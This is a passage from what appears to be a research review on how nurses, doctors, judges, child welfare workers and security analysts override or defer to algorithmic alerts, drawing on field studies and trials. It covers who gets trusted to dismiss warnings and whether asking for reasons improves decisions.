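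The results from Jeddah also give no sign that judgment improves steadily with rank. Residents there had somewhat lower odds than their colleagues of responding appropriately to alerts about drug interactions, but about five times the odds of responding appropriately to allergy alerts. Consultants, the most senior group, did not differ significantly from the others on any type of alert. The exact figures deserve little weight, because only 217 of the alerts concerned allergies and some of the paper's margins of error contradict its claims of statistical significance.

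### Whose override was it?

All of these comparisons assume that the person who was logged in made the decision. *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues, 2011) describes a hospital where this was often untrue. A researcher followed 14 specialty teams (46 doctors) on their rounds. Senior doctors strongly influenced which drugs patients got but rarely used the ordering system. Junior doctors entered most of the orders and nearly always ignored the alerts. They never mentioned an alert to the other doctors on the round.

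A log from such a hospital would show junior doctors overriding almost every alert, but a junior doctor may be entering a drug that the consultant has just chosen, and the consultant never sees the warning. A manager might well respond to the log by sending the junior doctors for training. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the consultant has real authority over the prescription, while the junior doctor controls whether the alert reaches anybody who could act on it. If the override turns out to be a mistake, the log will attribute the consultant's choice to the junior doctor and record nothing against the consultant.

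Doctors sometimes override an alert without making a decision about it. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they missed some alerts and processed others only superficially. The log may record the same override whether a doctor weighed the warning and rejected it or dismissed it unread, so a hospital that grades its staff on these entries is partly grading them on how tired they were.

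Logs can also be inaccurate about what happened to the patient. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. Some researchers counted an alert as accepted only if the doctor clicked the button to change the order, while others also searched the chart for later changes. Three articles used both methods on the same alerts, and the chart search gave acceptance rates about twice as high. In one, the rate rose from 18% to 47%. Many doctors evidently dismiss the window and then lower the dose anyway, although some might have done so without the alert.

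The opposite error occurs too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes many cases in which doctors appeared to accept an alert and then placed the order again. The researchers counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Without that rule, these cases would have been recorded as accepted alerts.

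### Reasons, roles and alarm limits

In the system that Slight and colleagues studied, prescribers had to give a reason before overriding a serious interaction alert, either by choosing one from a short list or by picking "other" and typing an explanation. The most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Prescribers had done the monitoring in only 36% of the appropriate overrides that gave this reason. Nobody seems to have made them follow through at the time. The list might have been quite useful if someone had compared these promises with the charts every month.

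In 80 of the appropriate overrides, prescribers chose "other" and left the text box empty. The researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of these, often that the patient had already taken both drugs together. The box therefore lacked sensible reasons that probably existed, and it also contained reasons that prescribers did not act on, so an auditor would learn more from the patient's notes.

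According to Hussain and colleagues, neither requiring a reason nor marking alerts by how serious they were appeared to make doctors accept more alerts. The only change that seemed to help was fitting alerts to people's roles. This meant sending certain alerts to pharmacists, not giving senior doctors more freedom. The pharmacists looked into the alerts and advised the doctor where necessary.

In the 22 studies that searched the charts, doctors accepted 39% of the advice that interrupted them in a pop-up window and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. Only four of those studies involved pharmacists, so there is little evidence that the adviser's role in particular affects acceptance. Hussain and colleagues suggest that doctors may accept more advice from pharmacists because pharmacists may be more polite than pop-up alerts, know more about drugs, and can discard irrelevant alerts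 before a doctor sees them.

If the last explanation is the main one, higher acceptance is not clearly an improvement. The pharmacist reviews alerts first and can dismiss one alone, like a Tier 1 analyst in a security operations centre. Doctors would accept a larger share of the remaining alerts even if pharmacists had dismissed some important warnings along with the trivial ones. To rule this out, someone would have to review the dismissed alerts. Still, a pharmacist's standing on drug doses has a better basis than seniority alone, because checking doses is a large part of the job.

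Some hospitals have given nurses authority over alarms. In a trial on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center, nurses could adjust the limits on heart monitors to suit each patient, and the number of audible alarms fell by 89% (Whalen et al., 2014). The hospital changed the default settings at the same time, so the nurses' adjustments account for only part of the fall. The result is promising for trusting bedside staff, but the alarm count is a kind of override rate, and it doesn't distinguish nurses who chose good limits from those who only reduced the noise.

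### Comparing judges with an algorithm

The best evidence on whether experience predicts good overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. These judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on each of two risks, missing a court date and being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge sees the scores and may override the recommendation. By law, these judges may consider only those two risks, which the researchers together call misconduct.

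Judges are easier to grade than doctors because their release decisions have one agreed goal, and the courts record whether released defendants met it. But judges differ in how lenient they are. A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, and her defendants will commit more misconduct even if she judges risk very well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

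Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, while the algorithm would have recommended releasing only 700. The researchers keep the number released at 800 and estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 800 defendants with the lowest scores. If 18% of the people she released commit misconduct and 16% of the algorithm's 800 would have, her overrides raised the misconduct rate by two percentage points. If the two rates are equal, she was merely more lenient than the algorithm. If hers is lower, she knew something that the algorithm's scores did not reflect.

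But nobody can observe the 16%, because the judge detained some of the algorithm's 800, and a person in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. Angelova and colleagues show that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants, from none to all, they assume would have committed misconduct.

They get around this by comparing judges. The court assigns cases almost at random, so every judge faces much the same mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants whose scores would put them in the algorithm's 800, a strict judge releases 80% and sees a misconduct rate of 12%, while a lenient judge releases 90% and sees 14%. Extending the line through those two points to a judge who releases all of them gives 16%. The real calculation applies the same principle to many judges and many different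 cutoffs. It depends on the line continuing in roughly the same direction, and the researchers got similar results with several ways of drawing it.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. According to the 2023 working paper, the overrides of nearly 70% of judges were no better than random.

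The working paper also compares the two groups of judges, who had similar years of experience, demographics and political affiliations. The better judges were no stricter or more lenient than the others. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, experience that a court might easily have considered a useful qualification. Because the better judges were only a tenth of the judges in one city, the comparison could have missed a modest effect of experience, but it was less likely to miss an effect large enough to justify trusting the longest-serving judges.

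A supervisor also could not have identified the good judges by counting their overrides, because both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In hiring, however, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018, cited in Angelova et al.) found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. Override rates may be more informative where people override mainly because they like their own hunches, but confirming that would require checking the outcomes.

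### What the better judges knew

The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug problems and finances. The others put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also relied too heavily on weak clues, such as an address in another state, and too little on strong ones.

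Judges in the weaker group were also easily swayed by recent events. After one of them heard a case in which somebody had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, that judge became much more likely to detain other defendants, including low-risk ones. This did not reduce misconduct among the people the judge released. The case was vivid but gave almost no information about the next defendant. A doctor who has just seen a patient die after a dismissed alarm may react the same way.

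Angelova and colleagues also tested the use of private information by training a second algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the facts on file. The better judges outperformed the algorithm trained on their decisions, so the information they used beyond the file was useful. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm trained on theirs. They would have made better decisions if they had applied their usual habits consistently to the facts on file and ignored everything else they noticed in the courtroom.

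The weaker judges do not seem to have done worse simply because they cared more about some types of misconduct than others, such as violent crime more than missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The results also held for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. Some judges may still have pursued goals that the law does not allow them to consider, but that would be a poor reason to excuse them from explaining their decisions.

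The court used this version of the algorithm between 2016 and early 2020. It was a simple algorithm that added up points for facts such as a defendant's age and past arrests. According to Angelova and colleagues, it predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. A modern AI system could also read interview notes or medical records, which might give it some of the information that made the better judges better. Fewer than 10% of judges might then improve on it. But the better judges might also learn to use a better tool, and the old records can't show which would happen.

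A court could in principle use this method to let the judges with the best track records override freely and ask the rest for reasons. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit everyone when people's abilities differ this much. But their method requires data on outcomes, many cases per judge and random assignment. Hospitals rarely assign patients at random, and they often give the hardest cases to the most senior doctors, whose records could look worse for that reason alone.

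Without such a method, a court would easily notice its mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but it would see no evidence of a mistake when she detains someone who would have behaved well. The officers who prepare the risk reports in this city can recommend an override if a supervisor approves, and they do so in about 8% of cases. Nearly all of these recommendations are to detain. The officers may be right about most of them, but they also have good reason to err toward detention, because nobody will discover those mistakes.

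### When a supervisor must approve the dismissal

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, an algorithm has helped them by turning hundreds of facts from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to be removed from home is high enough, the system labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against an investigation, but only if a supervisor agrees.

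For a time, the system miscalculated some of the facts used in its scores, often recording a zero where a family had a history with the authorities. This let researchers see how workers responded to wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct facts and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covers 11,802 calls, excluding those in which workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse.

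Of the calls with the mandatory label, workers sent 66% for investigation. When the fault had caused the label, they sent 57%. They could not see the correct score, so they must have been responding to something else, such as what the caller told them or the original records, which they could still open. They sent most of the wrongly labelled families for investigation, but these decisions were not necessarily mistakes. Many of the miscalculations were small, and a family just below the threshold may well have needed a visit.

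Workers did better at noticing danger that the score had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. More than half of the investigations where the true score was higher led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. A worker could order an investigation on her own authority, so the county had in effect made it easier to raise an alarm than to dismiss one.

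The supervisors' contribution is less clear. The 66% figure means about 34 of every 100 labelled calls ended without an investigation, presumably with a supervisor's approval, but De-Arteaga and colleagues do not report how often supervisors refused. If supervisors approved every request, workers made about 34 requests per 100 calls and the approval was a formality. If supervisors refused half, workers made about 68 and were often overruled. Requiring approval may also have had an effect without any refusals, because workers may have dropped doubtful requests they did not want to defend.

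A comparison over time doesn't separate these possibilities either. Among calls that would have received the label under the correct score, workers sent 58% for investigation before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards. The county introduced the score and the approval rule together, so the increase could have come from the score drawing attention to dangerous cases or from the rule making it more trouble to dismiss a call.

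The child welfare workers, who look much more capable than the bail judges, faced an easier test. They had to notice when an algorithm had bad data, and they could consult the correct data themselves, whereas the judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the workers mostly against the corrected score, which is a better prediction but not a record of what happened to the children. Nobody knows whether investigating the families the county never visited would have found anything, or how a detained defendant would have behaved.

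De-Arteaga and colleagues think it may have helped that the workers had learned to make these decisions from the raw records, without a score. All of the decisions took place within about 17 months of the tool's arrival. The researchers ask whether people who start the job with the score available will be as good at spotting its mistakes. They did not compare individual workers, so the data cannot show whether the longest-serving workers noticed the most errors.

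## Fieldwork with nurses and security analysts

Computer records show which overrides people made, but not the phone call in which a nurse persuades a doctor to take a warning seriously, or the reason a shift lead leaves an analyst's closed alerts alone. Researchers can learn about both by watching people at work and interviewing them. Their studies suggest that when superiors don't ask a subordinate for reasons, it is seldom because they know the subordinate's track record. More often, the subordinate has already given them facts they can check, they have no time to ask, or they never hear about the decision.

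### Telephone calls at Duke

Sepsis, an abnormal reaction to infection that can make organs fail, is the leading cause of death among hospital patients in the United States. Duke University's hospital first tried to catch it early with pop-up warnings. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that these appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of them.

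In November 2018 Duke introduced a replacement, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department. A machine-learning model scores every adult patient once an hour, and an iPad app lists those at high risk in red and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis in black. A rapid response nurse, who helps with patients who are getting worse, watches the iPad and calls the emergency physician in charge of the patient. The physician decides whether to treat. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis, and under the protocol she may not dismiss a high-risk alert, because the patient stays on the list until she and the physician have spoken.

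Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, studied how the nurses made this arrangement work, even though it reversed the usual chain of command. Hao, in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, quotes one nurse who remembered thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?" Attendings are the senior physicians responsible for patients. The nurses and physicians worked in different parts of the hospital and often did not know each other. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, points out that the nurses also did not see the patients they were calling about. They therefore lacked the advantage that the nurse with the loose lead had in the opening example.

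The model made the nurses' position harder in two ways. Only about one in five of the patients it flagged as high risk would develop sepsis, so a physician who doubted every such call would usually have been right. The model also didn't explain why it flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, said in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer when doctors asked why the software had flagged someone.

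The nurses worked around this by opening the patient's full chart when an alert appeared, before calling the physician. The designers had not planned this step, which one nurse called "due diligence". A nurse still couldn't say why the model had flagged the patient, but she could describe the patient's condition and answer the questions she expected, and the physician could check what she told him. In effect, she made her own judgment from the chart and defended that, so the physician accepted or rejected reasons that might have had little to do with the model's score.

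The nurses also learned which times of day to avoid and how to find out whether a doctor was in the mood to hear about an algorithm's prediction. According to Hao, they decided to make one call a day about several high-risk patients together, when the physicians were least busy. This must have made the calls less irritating, but it seems to conflict with the protocol, which told nurses to call immediately about each high-risk patient. At Duke the average time from admission to sepsis was about two hours. If the nurses kept strictly to one call a day, a patient flagged just after that call could have been septic for most of a day before the next one.

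Finally, the nurses had support from senior staff. Many emergency physicians, occupied with broken bones and psychiatric crises, did not think sepsis was much of a problem in their department. The hospital's clinical leaders, who saw the statistics for the whole hospital, disagreed. The project team sent these leaders regular results, and the department's medical and nursing directors told the physicians to expect the nurses' calls. A committee also met every month to discuss cases of missed or badly treated sepsis. A physician who dismissed a nurse's warning might therefore have had to explain himself later, which gave the nurse some of the senior staff's authority.

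Some staff trusted the model for poor reasons. One nurse wrongly thought it searched medical records for keywords. One doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have believed the model too readily at first and adjusted with experience.

Sendak and colleagues built the system they describe, although Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied it, had independent funding. The fieldwork consisted of 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation at one hospital. It is good evidence of what the nurses did, but weaker evidence that each tactic worked, since testing a tactic would require counting successful calls with and without it. Hospital managers said that care had improved dramatically. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the repeated calls kept sepsis in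 the physicians' minds, rather than because of the alerts themselves. If so, the nurses might have done nearly as much good with a worse model.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in northern California, sends automated alerts about ward patients to specially trained remote nurses instead of ward staff. Every hour, its Advance Alert Monitor calculates how likely a patient on an ordinary ward is to die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care, and it issues an alert when the risk over the next 12 hours reaches 8%. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and then contacts the physician. The remote nurse later checks that the staff follow the agreed procedures.

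This chain has one more step than Duke's, but the physician hears from a nurse in the same building who has just assessed the patient, which probably makes the warning easier to believe. The physician also has less need to trust the remote nurse, because the on-site nurse has already checked the remote nurse's judgment against the patient's condition.

Kaiser also limited alerts to about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. As a result, the model catches only 49% of the patients who deteriorate, and ward staff have to notice the rest unaided. Nurses seem to have some ability to do this. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital units to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, and the scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) but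 only 169 cases of deterioration. That is enough to assess nurses as a group, but far too few to identify the nurses whose worry deserves the quickest response. A nurse's worry may also partly cause the event it predicts, if she calls for help that gets the patient moved to intensive care.

The main evidence on the Advance Alert Monitor comes from *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020). Kaiser piloted the program at two hospitals, then introduced it at the other 19 in stages between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers used records to identify patients at hospitals not yet running the program who would have triggered an alert, and compared them with patients whose alerts had led to a response.

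Patients died within 30 days of the alert in 15.8% of hospitalizations with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (margin of error 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year. Death rates did not rise among patients who triggered no alert, as they might have if the alerts had drawn staff away from them.

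The remote nurses may deserve some of the credit, but the study cannot show how much, because no hospital in the main comparison got the alerts without them. Each hospital received the model and the remote nurses together with staff training, standard procedures for rescue and palliative care, and rapid response nurses on duty day and night with no patients of their own. The article also does not report how many alerts the remote nurses decided not to pass on, or what happened to those patients.

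Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in treatment that could explain the lower death rate and found no consistent ones. They concede that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might be responsible. Also, only the first three hospitals joined in random order, and the organizers scheduled the rest at their convenience.

Isolating the effect of filtering would require similar hospitals where the same alerts go straight to the ward. Kaiser's two pilot hospitals came closest, because clinicians there could see the scores, updated every six hours, on a dashboard. The researchers left both out of the main analysis because their procedures differed, and two hospitals could not have settled the question anyway. Duke's old pop-ups went straight to the staff, but nurses largely ignored them, and they changed neither death rates nor admissions to intensive care. This is consistent with filtering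 being helpful, but the pop-ups also used a cruder score than Kaiser's, so filtering was not the only difference.

### An alert's path through the tiers

In both hospital systems, more than one person hears about a serious alert, whereas in a security operations centre the first person to see an alert may be the only one who does. For *Ask Me Anything*, Filar, Seymour and Park (2017) studied several security teams through interviews, observation and mock attacks. They worked for Endgame, which was designing a product for such teams, so they paid most attention to problems that software might solve. But their description of a shift is unusually detailed.

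A typical Tier 1 analyst has about a year's experience and has taken a course lasting a week or two. Her shift begins with a briefing from the previous shift on open alerts and investigations. She then sorts new alerts as they arrive, a job that some companies now give to AI models. She closes alerts she thinks are harmless. When an alert looks suspicious, she creates a case and assigns it to an investigator or a Tier 3 analyst, who verifies the threat and deals with it.

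At the end of the shift she reports which alerts she handled, which she resolved and which are still open. The manager gets a larger report on trends every day or week and summarizes it for the company's executives. The manager therefore sees an alert she closed as part of a total. Nobody in this account has the regular task of reopening closed alerts to check whether she was right.

Tier 1 analysts, the most junior people in the centre, can dismiss a warning alone but usually have little or no authority to act against a suspected attack without asking somebody else. This is the reverse of the arrangement recommended earlier, in which almost anyone may stop a system and dismissals get more scrutiny. The limits on stopping have some justification, since disconnecting the wrong server can halt a company's business for hours, and even specialist incident responders typically need a decision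 from the network's owner. But a company that doesn't trust an analyst to disconnect a laptop has no obvious grounds for trusting her to declare it safe without a check.

Dismissing an alert is also the easier choice. Filar and colleagues found that creating incidents took a quarter of analysts' time, while sorting all the alerts took half. Some centres also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, according to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), so an analyst who closed every ticket unread would score very well.

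### Analysts and managers on false positives

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21, though the two groups may have overlapped. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and only 2 disagreed. They were much less certain about missed attacks, which are far harder to notice. Five agreed that their tools frequently missed attacks, 6 disagreed and 9 chose the neutral answer.

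Eleven of the 20 also said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition, rather than on the alerts, to detect attacks. These answers show that analysts value their intuition, but not how often it is right.

The interviewees said most "false positives" were really benign triggers, accurate alerts about acceptable activity. For instance, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the company has decided to keep because an old program needs it. An analyst can dismiss that alert only if she knows about the decision. Five of the seven centres in the interviews sold monitoring to other companies, so their analysts had to know such things about their clients' businesses. A long-serving employee who remembers why the old program is still there may deserve a lot of trust on this kind of alert, but no more than anyone else on other kinds.

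By contrast, Kokulu and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and found that false positives were not a major concern. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes partly from confusion over the term. An analyst who regards a benign trigger as a correct alert may honestly say that she has few false positives while closing hundreds of alerts that need no action.

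Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and their own analysts disagreed. Ndichu and colleagues summarize the disagreement as being about priorities and how well the tools work. This matters for referral trust because a manager who thinks a detector is excellent will probably consider an analyst careless if she dismisses most of its alerts, while one who thinks the detector is poor may consider her sensible. Either manager could reach that view without knowing whether the analyst's dismissals were correct.

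All of these interviews depend on what people chose to tell a stranger about their work. Alahmadi and colleagues reached analysts through senior people in their organizations, some of whom asked to see the survey questions first. One centre insisted that several staff be interviewed together, so a junior analyst there may have withheld opinions about her seniors' judgment.

### Right decisions with wrong explanations

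The newest field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), tested 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre on six cases built from real alerts there. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words. In one case, the centre's own scanner had set off 15 alerts while checking the network for weaknesses. In another, an unstable wireless connection had caused the alarm.

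Analysts made the correct decision in 83% of the answers, but only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause. So in at least 44% of the answers, an analyst made the right decision but gave a wrong or imprecise explanation. A supervisor who accepted only decisions with a correct explanation would have rejected more than half of the correct decisions.

The analysts may have had real skill that they could not put into words, as experienced people often do, or they may have guessed well. The 83% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because at least four of the six cases had harmless causes, so someone who called every alarm false would have been right at least 67% of the time. The study is too small to distinguish skill from guessing, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other centres.

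A wrong explanation can do harm later even when the decision was right. An analyst who correctly closes the scanner's alerts but thinks a faulty printer caused them may then write an exception for printers. A supervisor who heard her explanation could have prevented that. This is another reason to let people close single alerts without explanation but question them before they change a rule.

The accuracy of the analysts' explanations did not correlate with their expertise or their confidence. That is a problem for organizations, since a supervisor who asks for reasons will naturally be influenced by how experienced the analyst is and how sure she sounds. Few centres seem to have tested this. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study in which working analysts had to justify their decisions about alerts, and it had four participants. Analysts do have to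 explain their mistakes when a customer asks about them, but those conversations cover only known failures, so nobody learns how good the explanations for correct decisions would have been.

### Halting a flight deck

The best-known fieldwork on junior people with the power to stop an operation comes from US Navy aircraft carriers. In the 1980s, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, went to sea to learn how carriers had so few serious accidents while launching and landing aircraft on crowded decks with young crews and constant turnover. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior, and was obliged to do so if he saw a danger.

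His superiors might later review the decision and even criticize it, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often praised him publicly if he was right. This is an unexplained override, with reasons given afterwards. The promise not to punish matters because a sailor who expected to be punished for a mistaken stop would have good reason to hesitate, just as the Polish employment advisers hesitated to overrule their algorithm.

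The researchers also saw that officers gave orders in the usual way when operations were slow. When many aircraft were landing, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and that might be an experienced petty officer rather than the most senior person present. Later writers called this *deference to expertise*. It depends on people knowing who the expert is, which crews learned through long training together. The cruiser *Gettysburg* and the rest of its carrier group had too little such training before the 2024 shootdown.

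The flight deck suits such a rule because a pilot who is waved off can usually circle and try again, and everybody can see that operations have stopped. The rule does not give the sailor similar power to declare a hazard harmless. The researchers also chose carriers for their good safety record and did not compare them with accident-prone ones, which might have had the same rule.

### When superiors stop asking

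| Setting | Who responds first | Can that person dismiss a warning alone? | Can that person act on it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurse | No, must speak to the physician | No, the physician decides on treatment |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse | Not clear from the published article | No, contacts a nurse at the hospital |
| Security operations centre | Tier 1 analyst | Yes | Rarely |
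| Carrier flight deck | Any sailor who sees a danger | The rule covers only stops | Yes, can halt operations |

People go unquestioned for different reasons in each of these places. The sailor's superiors let him act first because asking would take too long, and they can question him afterwards. A Duke physician who stopped arguing with a nurse had probably heard enough about the patient to decide for himself. The Tier 1 analyst's manager asks nothing about a closed alert because he sees only the total. The manager's silence is not trust, even though the analyst can dismiss warnings more freely than the sailor or the nurse.

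The higher-ranking person's judgment tends to prevail when acting on a warning has serious drawbacks and there is time to consult someone, as with treating a patient or disconnecting a server. Sometimes that person is also better informed. The emergency physician could examine the patient, while the nurse on the telephone had only the chart and a score that was wrong four times out of five, so it was reasonable for the physician to decide.

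Rank does seem to have affected how the nurses had to deliver their information. They waited for quiet moments and sounded out the physician's mood before giving him facts that he needed anyway. A senior colleague with the same facts would probably have just called. Interviews cannot confirm this guess, because a physician may sincerely say that the chart convinced him when the nurse's confident voice, or the knowledge that his director supported the project, actually persuaded him. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give physicians identical facts from callers of different rank.

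## Experiments on reasons, rank and passed-on trust

Allegheny County introduced its risk score and its approval rule together, and Kaiser Permanente's hospitals got their alerts and their remote nurses together, so nobody can tell which change produced the improvement. Experiments can avoid this problem by making one change for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else. Their results suggest that asking people for reasons usually improves decisions, at least while the requests continue, and that refusing an override can delay treatment that patients need. The experiments on rank and on trust between colleagues are weaker evidence about organizations, because none of them varied anyone's rank.

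### Reasons that colleagues could read

Antibiotics do not help people with flu or most coughs and colds, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce this prescribing among 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three for 18 months.

One remedy was *accountable justification*. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an illness of this kind, the software prompted them for a written reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record stated that no justification had been given. Cancelling the prescription removed the prompt. Clinicians could prescribe the antibiotic whatever they typed, but anyone who later opened the record could read it, and few doctors would want a colleague to see a weak reason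 such as "patient insisted".

Clinicians who had to justify themselves cut their inappropriate prescribing from about 23% of visits to 5%. Practices that received none of the interventions also improved, from 24% to 13%, perhaps because all the clinicians had training on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. Asking for reasons therefore probably accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the 18-point drop.

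*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot trial of the same three remedies, shows how large the general improvement can be. The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year across all the clinicians, and the researchers found no significant link between any of the remedies and prescribing for these illnesses. The pilot could easily have missed a real effect, because so few inappropriate prescriptions were left to prevent. But a clinic that had introduced written justifications for everybody at once would have seen the same fall and might well have credited the justifications.

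The improvement in the larger trial faded after the researchers switched the software off. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the justification group's rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the following year, while the control group's continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The difference was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians seem to have prescribed more carefully because the software prompted them for a justification, and to have partly stopped doing so after the prompts ended.

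Another remedy, a monthly email comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the best performers, lasted better. A year after the emails stopped, that group's rate had risen only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly lower than the control group's. The emails gave clinicians something close to their own track record without asking for reasons. Providing this takes less work than reviewing each decision, but it requires an agreed standard for a bad decision, which the trial had in the prescribing guidelines.

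The trial cannot show whether the request also discouraged good prescriptions. Meeker and colleagues counted only visits for illnesses that do not call for antibiotics, and left out patients with certain other conditions, so almost any fall in prescribing counted as an improvement. Among patients who had gone without antibiotics, about 1.4% came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection in practices that had both the justifications and the emails, compared with 0.4% in the control practices. The two measures together may have discouraged a few prescriptions that patients needed, but the numbers are small and the other combinations showed no clear increase.

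### Accountability for following a machine

The clinicians in that trial had to explain why they went against a guideline. Psychologists who study automation have more often worried about people who follow a machine too readily, and have tested whether holding these people accountable makes them check the machine.

In the experiment with 80 students described earlier, those with an automated aid followed about four of its six wrong instructions. Of these students, 23% followed all six, and only one followed none. When Skitka asked them how reliable the aid was, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underestimated the aid, so exaggerated faith in it doesn't explain the errors very well. More likely, many students were busy keeping a symbol on a moving target and did not look at the gauges.

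Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether students did better on a similar task when they expected to answer for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as keeping the symbol on target, did not have the same effect. Judging security analysts by how many tickets they close, as some centres do, is therefore unlikely to make them check the system's output.

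Accountability may help most when an automated aid is less reliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an automated aid that was correct either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

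Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights where they could make the same two kinds of error. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation. Feeling responsible could make people careful, or careful people could be more likely to feel responsible. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives at work, so a researcher's request to justify themselves in a simulator may have added little. Experienced nurses and missile warning crews might react like the pilots rather than like the students.

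Skitka's report to NASA also describes an experiment in which crews of two missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone. This fits the earlier argument that a second reviewer adds little protection if both rely on the same source, in this case the aid.

Organizations also have to choose whether to hold people accountable for their reasoning or their results. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, the organizers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy outperformed those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time. But accountability for reasoning led people to share what they knew more effectively, which made observers more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable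 only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

This supports giving people standing based on their track record where one exists. But every forecaster in a tournament eventually learns the answer. Where nobody learns how dismissed alerts turned out, an organization can only judge the reasoning. Its staff may then learn from each other's explanations if those explanations are right. Most were not in the European security operations centre that Moosmann and colleagues studied.

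### Explaining a yes as well as a no

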